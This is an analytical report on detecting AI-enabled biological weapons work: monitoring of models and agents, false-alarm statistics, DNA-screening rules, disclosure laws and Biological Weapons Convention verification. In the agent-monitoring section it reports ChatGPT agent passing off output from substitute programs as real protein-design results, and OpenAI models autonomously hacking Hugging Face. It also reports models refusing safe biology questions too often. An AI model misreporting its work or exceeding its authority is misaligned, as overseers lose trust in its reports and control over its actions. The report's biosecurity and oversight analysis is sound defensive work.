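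Safeguards already limit how legitimate researchers can use AI models. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so biologists without special access often don't get the company's best system. OpenAI's red-teamers, who all had relevant PhDs, reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed too cautious in safe conversations about biology. These reports don't give an error rate, because the red-teamers weren't using the model as ordinary scientists would, but they show the problem was easy to find.

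Applying for access takes time, and some scientists will find it harder than others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested relying on the procedures that pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous materials. That would suit large companies. A small university group, a start-up or a laboratory in a poorer country may have less paperwork to show, even if its work is just as safe. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that checking users' credentials can be complicated and may create barriers for legitimate users.

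Steph Guerra of RAND argues for "managed access and not blanket prohibitions", with a precise definition of who counts as a legitimate user. She points to the existing controls on human genome data, but those mainly protect the people whose data is stored. An AI provider would have to judge whether a scientist's project might endanger other people, and reassess it as the project changed.

### Gaps in the provider's view

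Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. Filters can still block a message when it arrives, but investigators can't read earlier ones. Anthropic ran into this problem with the grant for work at a military institute. It now argues that providers need to keep at least basic records to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. Many legitimate companies would resist, because their conversations could reveal an unpatented drug or a patient's data.

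A provider also sees only the part of a project that passes through its own models. A scientist may use one company's model to write a grant application, a second company's to analyse data and no AI in the laboratory. Each company would then see only a fragment that might look harmless, which is one argument for sharing information between them. Once an open-weight model runs on someone else's machine, its developer cannot see how that person uses it.

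Specialised biological models rarely have filters that run during use, partly because such filters are technically difficult to build. A chatbot's filter can be trained to recognise a request for help with a weapon, but a protein model's filter would have to recognise a dangerous protein, perhaps one that nobody has seen before.

Guerra thinks safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. Anthropic's experience with the returning platform operator supports her view.

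### Monitoring AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in response to one sentence from its user, so the provider also has to look at the agent's tool calls, which are its instructions to other software. These show which databases the agent searched, which biological models it ran and any orders it sent to a laboratory.

A provider can also use logs of tool calls to check what an agent reports about its own work. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a protein-design program, the agent couldn't install or run it. It wrote substitute programs and presented their output as results from the real tool. Someone who read only the final answer would have thought the agent had designed proteins with specialist software, but a log of its actions would show that the software never ran. The failure is reassuring about one agent's abilities in 2025, but an inaccurate report could also hide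 work that an agent did do.

Laboratory orders may be more informative, because they show that a project is moving from the computer into the physical world. But a large number of orders is not a sign of danger. OpenAI and the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and ran about 36,000 experiments to find a cheaper way to make proteins. The model proposed experiments, the laboratory carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Any alarm based on the number of experiments would have gone off, even though this was legitimate work done openly by two well-known companies.

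A project of that size also makes human review difficult. At one minute per experiment, a person would need 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to check all 36,000. A more practical approach would be to approve the aim, the materials and the permitted range of experiments in advance, then have software stop anything outside those limits. The reviewer would still need to know enough biology to set the limits sensibly, especially if the agent was meant to look for unexpected results.

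OpenAI's biological threat analysis for Astra lists autonomous agents as possible threat actors, along with lone individuals, groups, states and insiders. OpenAI has also given its customers a monitoring system that it first used internally. The system examines an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has gone beyond the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI's examples involve misusing data and making destructive changes, not laboratory work, but an agent that started an unrequested experiment would also be exceeding its instructions.

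This monitoring runs alongside the agent without holding each action for approval, so OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the system intervenes. It may also miss some misbehaviour, and its coverage varies between products. A late intervention could be easier to manage in biology than in cybersecurity, because a computer command may take effect immediately, while a laboratory can hold an order until a person has looked at it. Chan and colleagues' proposal that agents wait for human approval before safety-critical steps would be most practical at that point.

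There seems to be no public report of an AI agent starting hazardous biological work that nobody had asked for. In each of Anthropic's five cases, people chose the research and directed Claude. Agents have taken unauthorized actions in other fields, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and The Irish Times reports that this has increased concern about biology. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the newspaper that he expects a similar shock involving AI and biology, and possibly a real biological weapons incident, within a year.

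The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that agents don't do this. Few agents can order laboratory work yet, and OpenAI began monitoring customers' agents only with Astra, in September 2026. An agent that only designed something on a computer might leave no trace outside the provider's logs, but one that ordered an experiment would also leave a record at the laboratory, where staff could ask which person had approved it.

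## How often would an alarm be false, and does combining signals help?

Hazardous biological work is so rare that most alarms about it will be false, even if the detector seldom makes a mistake. A second signal might remove nearly all of those false alarms or hardly any, depending on whether the same innocent people set off both.

### One detector

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000,000 accounts use an AI model for biology, and that 10 of them belong to people doing hazardous work. A detector catches 90% of the hazardous accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 hazardous accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are correct.

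Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the same result. Let H mean that an account is hazardous and A that the detector flags it. P(A | H) is then the probability of an alarm if the account is hazardous, and P(H | A) is the probability that the account is hazardous if there is an alarm:

P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H)]

= (0.9 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999)

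≈ 0.009

The numerator is the share of all accounts that are both hazardous and flagged. The denominator is the share of all accounts that are flagged, and nearly all of those are harmless. The share of hazardous accounts that the detector catches (90%) is easily confused with the share of its alarms that are correct, which is 100 times smaller here.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. With 100 hazardous accounts instead of 10, about 8% of the alarms would be right, and with only one, less than 0.1% would be. The invented false positive rate is also optimistic, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a rate of about 3% on the much easier task of telling whether a computing job was AI training.

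The share of correct flags in a test doesn't carry over to real use either. About 65% of flags were correct in the test of OpenAI's second-stage monitor, but the share could be well below that in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are probably far rarer.

### Two detectors

If a second signal catches 90% of hazardous accounts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, investigators could examine only the accounts that set off both signals. This example assumes the errors are independent, meaning that a harmless account that sets off the first signal is no more likely than any other harmless account to set off the second. About 8 of the 9 hazardous accounts and 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones would remain, so 45% of the alarms would be right.

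Legitimate pathogen research could easily set off both detectors. If half of the harmless accounts that the first detector flagged also set off the second, 500 false alarms would remain and only 1.6% of the alarms would be correct.

| Accounts to investigate | Hazardous | Harmless | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first detector | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both, independent errors | 8 | 10 | 45% |
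| Flagged by both, half of the false alarms shared | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Flagged by either, independent errors | Nearly 10 | About 11,000 | 0.09% |

In the last row, investigators examine every account that either detector flags. They miss almost nobody, but about 11,000 of the accounts they examine are harmless.

Bayes' rule is easier to apply to several signals in terms of odds. Each new signal multiplies the odds that an account is hazardous by a likelihood ratio:

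likelihood ratio = chance that a hazardous account sets it off ÷ chance that a harmless account sets it off

Both chances must be calculated only for accounts that the earlier signals have already flagged. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90, for the independent second signal and 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, for the overlapping one.

Independence matters more than the number of signals, because matching one signal with a ratio of 90 would take eight signals with a ratio of 1.8 each. By then, fewer than 4 of the original 10 hazardous accounts would still be on the list, because each signal misses a tenth of those that remain.

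Testing each detector separately would not show how often both flag the same harmless accounts. In both versions of the example, the second detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless accounts, or about 10,000. The versions differ only in how many of those accounts the first detector has also flagged. Measuring that overlap would require running both detectors on the same harmless accounts. This is possible because there are many legitimate laboratories to recruit, whereas known weapons projects are scarce.

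### RAND's case for pooling signals

The idea that weak signals become informative together is central to *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which RAND published in August 2026. Steph Guerra, its lead author, and her colleagues start from the premise that no single safeguard can prevent an AI-enabled biological attack. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools.
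- One expands the screening of customers and products for the biological materials an attacker would need.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing who was responsible, and a rapid response to outbreaks.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

RAND wants detection as well as restrictions because a group with money and specialists can get around the restrictions. Such a group might deal with several AI companies, DNA makers and materials suppliers, each of which would see only a small part of the project. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the signals from these activities look ambiguous individually but "form identifiable patterns of concern when analyzed collectively". Collecting them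 would require a central information-sharing system, which RAND thinks no company, agency or country could build alone.

RAND is right that nobody can recognise a pattern without seeing enough of it. But a vaccine laboratory also uses AI models, orders DNA and buys biological materials, so its pooled records will show a pattern too. Pooled records are convincing evidence of hazardous work only if they contain something that ordinary pathogen research doesn't explain.

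The central system would also have to establish that two signals concern the same person or project. Institutions' names are easier to compare than those of individual users, but matching records by institution can combine alarms from unrelated people. Suppose a university has 100 harmless accounts, each with a 1% chance of setting off the second detector. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A scientist flagged by the first detector would then probably appear to have set off the second as well, when the alarm came from a colleague's account.

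Sharing signals can also make them less independent. If one company tells another that it has flagged a customer, the second company will look harder and be more ready to see something wrong. Any alarm it raises then partly repeats the first, but an official who receives both reports may count them as two separate pieces of evidence. Companies could reduce this problem by each recording what they had seen before learning what the others thought.

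RAND says some of the nine measures will take years to build and test, and several will lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Axios that AI's biological capabilities were advancing fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). If so, there is still time to measure how often these systems would flag legitimate laboratories before anyone has to rely on them.

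Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, has become more optimistic about combining signs of misuse from across the supply chain (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Its new programme will start with contract research organisations, automated laboratories, and materials such as live pathogens. Sentinel Bio also wants to develop ways of passing signs of misuse to law enforcement, which it considers an increasingly important addition to refusing requests and limiting access.

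### Orders for synthetic DNA

Orders for synthetic DNA are the most developed outside signal. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 showed that gene synthesis was dual-use, and that by the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily.

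Companies that screen DNA orders check both the order and the customer. Gammack describes the procedure from such a company's viewpoint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software looks for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

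DNA orders are not independent of AI use, even though they come from a different company's records and show that a project may be moving from a computer into a laboratory. A virologist who asks a chatbot about a dangerous virus may well order part of that virus's genetic sequence for the same legitimate reason. If an AI filter and DNA screening software both react to subject matter, they will therefore tend to flag the same harmless people.

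The overlap should be much smaller among people who don't work with pathogens. Students, journalists and novelists may ask alarming questions, but they rarely order DNA. If 100 of the 1,000 falsely flagged accounts in the invented example belong to pathogen laboratories, and half of those also set off the DNA alarm, they produce 50 false alarms. The other 900 accounts add 9 more at the ordinary rate of 1%. That makes 59 false alarms in total, and 12% of the combined alarms are correct. DNA screening would clear nearly all the people who were only curious, but most of the remaining false alarms would involve professional scientists.

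Checking the customer may separate those scientists from impostors better than checking the sequence. Pathogen research can explain an order for a particular sequence, but it doesn't usually explain a false name or an institution with no record of the customer, so customer checks would be more independent of an AI filter than sequence checks are. Like identity checks by cloud providers, though, they would do little against a covert programme inside a real institute.

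*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests connecting the two stages more directly. One of its seven priorities is to screen metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis. These records could show a DNA maker how someone arrived at a design, which might explain an honest customer's odd-looking order. Because the records and the order would describe the same project, the records would be more useful as context than as a second independent alarm.

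Screening software also makes mistakes. Most current systems compare orders with databases of known threats, and Gammack warns that this becomes less reliable as AI helps people design sequences that look unfamiliar. Teran reports similar doubts among analysts, and says current proposals recommend exploring screening based on what a sequence does. That change is hard to put into practice. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote on 2 October that an American standard was due to switch from screening by resemblance to screening by function on 13 October, but that the promised guidance had still not appeared.

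Monrad and colleagues have long championed DNA screening and remain confident in it, but they accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped. They say they would then give it lower priority.

### American rules on DNA screening

In the United States, screening is becoming compulsory for some buyers but not for the whole market. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with government life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026 with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027.

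The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, describes new U.S. rules for buying synthetic DNA in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the screening by acting as an adversary. The old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

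The reporting rules matter most for combining signals. Operators of the verified software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. Federal authorities could then see orders from many companies together, and the stored records would let investigators look back over a slow project. But if reports reach the FBI before anyone has questioned the customer, most will probably concern legitimate researchers.

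A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. These penalties depend on federal funding, so the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen them all, but the policy does not require it to.

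Outside experts gave the policy qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford as calling the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. Endy also said NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague and expected a heavy workload for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

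Only Congress can extend the duty to screen to the whole American market. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, had not passed by 12 November, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the combined bill early in its next term. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, would require all companies to screen orders and customers if they sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Companies that broke these rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and individuals up to $500,000.

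The bill would also create a system to combine information about suspicious orders from different suppliers. The Commerce Department or an independent organisation would run it, and each supplier would submit its information in a form that protects privacy. This is close to the shared infrastructure that RAND wants, but it would cover only DNA orders and would not connect them to anyone's use of an AI model.

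FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June calling for compulsory screening. FAI, an American think tank, helped organise the letter. With compulsory screening, DNA makers that already screen would no longer lose orders to competitors that skip the expense. The AI companies would gain a later check on work that their own filters miss, and other firms would carry most of the cost.

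American law could also affect suppliers abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) finds similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that conditions for selling in the American market might spread screening without an international agreement. Those conditions would not affect suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

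### Obstacles to sharing

RAND acknowledges that its strategy needs "legal clarification". Privacy is the most obvious difficulty, because a biologist's AI conversations and DNA orders together reveal more about her work than either does alone. The Senate bill would exempt customer information in the pooled reports from public records requests, but it does not address AI conversations, which can contain far more information than an order form.

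Companies could reduce the exposure by sharing an alert first and the evidence later. A company would report that it had a serious concern about a customer, and a central body would check whether anyone else had reported the same customer. Only a match would justify asking for details. But an alert alone wouldn't include the company's reason for concern, so nobody could judge whether two alarms were independent.

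Competition law can also limit what rival companies tell each other about their customers. If several AI companies shared information about a biotechnology firm and then all refused to serve it, the firm could reasonably suspect a boycott. An independent organisation like the one in the Senate bill could receive reports without passing them between competitors, and each company could then make its own decision. However, a customer who loses access everywhere is harmed about as much even if the companies decided separately.

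Companies may also fear being sued by a customer they wrongly report, or being blamed for an attack by one they didn't report. The second fear could lead them to report almost everything, which would add false alarms and make the true ones harder to find. American banking law protects banks from customers' lawsuits over reports of suspicious transactions. A similar rule for biology would encourage honest reporting, but if it also protected careless reports, innocent scientists would suffer.

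A detailed report of a dangerous request may itself contain dangerous information. The more people who receive it, the more likely it is to leak, and a central collection of such reports would attract thieves. Most recipients need to know only who the customer is, how serious the concern is and what kind of evidence supports it. A few vetted specialists could examine the technical content in a secure system, much as Pannu and colleagues propose for sharing evaluations.

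Congress is also considering how biotechnology companies share information about attacks on their own systems. One bill introduced in September would bring the industry's information-sharing organisations into federal planning, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. The bill is meant to protect biotechnology from malicious actors, so it would not by itself create a channel for reporting suspicious customers.

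### Responding to an alarm that is probably wrong

A false alarm can cut off a scientist's access to an AI model, delay her experiment or put her name in a police file. If companies share the accusation, she may have to clear herself with each of them, and some may never learn that she has been cleared. Researchers who work on dangerous pathogens for good reasons would suffer most, even though a country needs them in an outbreak.

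Doing nothing until the evidence is conclusive would be reckless too. A simple way to weigh the two is to let p be the probability that an alarm is right. Acting on it is then worthwhile if:

p × harm the action prevents > (1 − p) × harm the action does to an innocent person

With only the first detector in the invented example, an action has to prevent about 110 times as much harm as it causes, but with two independent detectors the factor falls to about 1.2. The best argument for erring on the side of caution is that a pandemic could kill millions, so even a factor of 110 may seem easy to reach. But the formula counts only the harm that the action prevents, and closing an AI account may prevent very little if the user turns to another company's model, as happened in one of Anthropic's cases.

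A sensible response starts with steps that do little damage if the alarm is false and becomes more severe as evidence accumulates. DNA makers that screen already do this when they question a customer before deciding whether to fill an order. An AI company can similarly ask what the work is for, or switch off only its most sensitive capabilities while it checks. In the example, investigating all 1,009 accounts for two hours each would take one person about a year. Investigating only the 18 accounts that set off both independent detectors would take a week, which is manageable for a specialist. A 45% chance that an alarm is right would justify temporarily holding an order or telling the authorities, but not a public accusation.

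The Senate bill has several such provisions. It offers suppliers government help with ambiguous orders and a grace period to correct their procedures after a failed audit. It also lets suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimate work. Faster review would spare many scientists needless delay but would make the check weakest for a hazardous project inside a respected institution.

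Graded responses also let a company learn from its mistakes, because a company that bans people on the first alarm will seldom find out whether it was right. If staff record how each case ended, they can see which combinations of signals usually have an innocent explanation and stop treating them as suspicious.

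## Can outsiders tell whether a developer or a state is doing hazardous work?

A model provider can investigate a customer who plans dangerous research, but outsiders can use its monitoring records to check the provider itself only if the provider shares them. If a company's own scientists were doing the hazardous work, the company would control the logs. The same is true of a government that runs its own models in its own laboratories. In both cases, outsiders have to rely on disclosure laws and on evaluators who test models. States are also bound by the Biological Weapons Convention if they have joined it, but the treaty has no inspectors.

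### What developers have to disclose

The EU AI Act gives officials the most information. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the compute level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signatories must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and they send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The public may get only a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers.

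California's law, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. The largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they also summarise their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety. New York and Illinois take much the same approach.

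| Law | Who is told | When | A model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office; the public sees at most a summary | Within two weeks of reaching the compute level; by market release, for signatories of the code; after a serious incident | Mostly not covered |
| California | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | At release; within 15 days of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Covered for the largest developers, who send the state a summary about every three months |
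| New York | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027; within 72 hours of an incident | Broadly follows California |
| Illinois | The public; state authorities | From January 2027, with some duties a year later | Broadly follows California |

The laws differ most on internal use. The European duties apply to models a company puts on the market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. A developer that built a powerful model solely for its own biologists could therefore have very few obligations to the AI Office. California does ask developers about internal use, but the company writes the assessment itself and sends the state only a summary, which the public has no right to see. The company may also propose a different schedule for sending it.

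These laws have developers assess whether their own models are capable of contributing to a catastrophe, but none requires a developer to disclose what biological experiments it is doing. Most developers of specialised biology models fall outside the laws because their models use too little compute. The EU Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a state weapons programme even inside the EU.

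California's whistleblower protection may be the most useful provision against deliberate concealment. It forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, but it covers only employees whose job involves managing such risks. A laboratory scientist elsewhere in the company would have to rely on more general laws.

### What evaluators can examine

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency that will also test DNA-screening software. The Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name and role in June 2025, telling it to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, including biological ones.

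Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has a similar job. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) lists AI help with chemical and biological weapons among the institute's main concerns and says the institute will work with the government's defence laboratory to assess risks. In October 2026 the government gave it another £120 million. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading AI models. However, no British law obliges a developer to let it test a model.

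An evaluator's findings depend on what the company provides, such as ordinary access to the model, a version without trained refusals or, for a biological model, a list of the training data. Evidence that the company is doing hazardous work would have to come from other records, such as logs of its staff's use of the model or its laboratory notebooks. A capability evaluation doesn't normally include those records, and asking for them would be closer to an audit or a police search.

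SecureBio, which tests models for several companies, complains that access varies by developer, that companies often set the scope of the testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on what evaluators find. SecureBio is asking for more of the work it does, but it is also well placed to know about these problems. A company that sets the scope can leave out the most worrying question without lying. SecureBio proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they submit to testing and fix the risks it reveals. That would give honest companies a reason to look for problems, but a company that already knew its research was indefensible would have little to gain.

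Under a law passed in 2026, a Virginia state commission is studying whether expert-led organisations could run a voluntary scheme to check AI systems against safety benchmarks and award a seal to those that pass.

SecureBio also describes what can happen when officials lack an established way to get information. After Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, officials raised concerns in informal talks that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted the restrictions. The dispute was mainly about cyberattacks.

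One remedy is to agree in advance what evidence should lead to what action. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop that RAND and NTI held alongside the Paris AI summit. Participants wanted specific, measurable indicators tied to "if–then" responses, even where nobody can quantify the overall risk.

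### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* notes that the government calls it the first dedicated institution of its kind but has given few details of how it will work. The official announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit that will initially work to detect emerging biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

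The announcement does not mention inspecting AI developers or investigating laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the lab up to £200 million in computing, model credits, technical support and access to their models. If the lab took on an investigative role, it would have trouble convincing people that it was impartial while it depended on those companies for its tools.

A disease outbreak with an unusual pattern could help expose hazardous work indirectly, and neither an AI company nor a government can delete that evidence from a server. But this evidence arrives after people or animals have fallen ill, whereas AI signals are meant to give a warning before then.

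### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes its central rule, the general purpose criterion, as prohibiting everything relevant to the Convention unless a country holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule therefore covers agents not yet discovered. It also makes a breach hard to prove, because the same laboratory work can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

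The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for verifying compliance. Negotiators spent years on a legally binding protocol that would have added one, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Members instead exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks, known as confidence-building measures. No one visits the sites to check these declarations, and many countries don't submit them.

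Inspections would be difficult even if everyone agreed to them. Biological weapons work is harder to recognise than a missile silo, and its traces are much easier to remove. The Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that weapons work often looks the same as legitimate research, that laboratories contain commercial secrets, and that staff can clean up quickly.

Without inspectors, governments judge for themselves whether other countries comply. The US State Department publishes its judgements in an annual report. According to The Washington Times (2025), the 2025 edition repeated concerns about Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents with possible dual uses. Such reports draw on secret intelligence, so readers can't weigh the evidence.

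A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, alleging that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were part of a weapons programme. The Council rejected its request for an investigation, and Russia never proved the claim. The procedure did not produce an outcome that both sides accepted, and chatbot logs from an American company probably wouldn't have either.

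### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise after more than two decades of American reluctance. He spent less than two minutes on the subject, and *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published an accompanying plan.

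The first reactions were hopeful. The Kremlin's spokesman called the idea brilliant and suggested writing it into international agreements, according to Trud's *Може ли биологичните оръжия да бъдат център на тежестта в преговорите*, a Bulgarian article based on American commentary. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised members to stop scrutinizing the details and use the political opportunity.

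The details were due at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. UNODA's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could support "implementation, verification, and enforcement" of the Convention. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, trace the source of an attack and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. According to The Trench, the speakers also avoided questions about how to ensure that such a system worked and maintain confidence in it.

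CBW Events (2025), an independent report on the meetings, was more favorable. It found many aspects unresolved but interpreted the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political attention. However, the United States submitted no working paper, and the formal meeting that week lasted only a day because Russia blocked its agenda.

DiNanno described AI as a tool for analysing evidence from other sources, and none of the uses he listed involves computing records, model evaluations or a provider's logs. According to the Georgetown article, too, AI could be most useful outside the laboratory, combining national declarations with public and commercial information in many languages. This would be easier for countries that publish a lot about their biology than for those that publish little. Someone would still have to contradict a false declaration.

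Adding the three AI signals would create a different problem of trust. Private companies hold most of the relevant records, and many of the largest companies are American. Other governments would have to trust that the records they received were complete and unaltered, and the companies would have to show confidential customer data to foreign officials.

The main negotiations have continued without an American text on AI verification. Members broadly agree that the Convention's next review conference, in 2027, should set up a working group on compliance and verification. In February 2026 the United States proposed limiting the group's scope to the first two articles, which ban weapons and require the destruction of existing ones, but many other delegations wanted a wider scope. In August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), American diplomats raised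 questions about the words "legally-binding".

By the end of that session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report. The rest includes some of the hardest questions, and any country can block the whole document. Only five negotiating days remain, scheduled for 7–11 December (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). Even if the negotiations succeed, countries will only have agreed to begin talking about verification.

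Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". The record since September 2025 partly supports him. Others are working on less ambitious improvements. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, reports that the UN's disarmament research institute has held discussions on practical ways for science to support the Convention. Her colleague Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to farming and to military equipment. AI companies' tests concentrate on human disease, so they would be a poor guide to either kind of threat.

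### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked civilian and did some real medical work. Western intelligence agencies had satellite pictures of suspicious buildings, but a large microbiology plant in such a picture could also be a vaccine factory.

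In spring 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not investigate in Russia until 1992. It found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the laboratory.

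Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what the network was for, which couldn't be learned from the pictures. The programme had been running for about 15 years by then.

If a state ran a similar programme today, records of rented chips would look unremarkable for large biological institutes, and there would be no such records if the programme used its own machines. Outsiders would not see its test results unless it published them, although evaluations of publicly available models would indicate how much those models could help its scientists.

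Access records have a better chance of being useful. In Anthropic's case of the grant for work at a military institute, the users' own documents gave the location of the work. Most of Biopreparat's staff did not know the real purpose of their work. Staff like them might describe their projects just as openly, but they would sincerely describe them as peaceful. An analyst reading such descriptions in 1985 could have learned which institutes were working together and on which organisms, but would still have needed Pasechnik to explain why.

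### Iraq's mobile laboratories

In February 2003 Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological agents, but the factories did not exist. A presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all the intelligence about them had come from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

Powell's case had seemed stronger because he cited several sources. One source other than Curveball had links to an Iraqi opposition group, and American military intelligence had already labelled him a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people preparing the speech. Analysts also had evidence against Curveball's story, because satellite images showed a wall where he said the trucks drove in and out of a building. Some analysts suggested that Iraq had put up the wall to deceive satellites.

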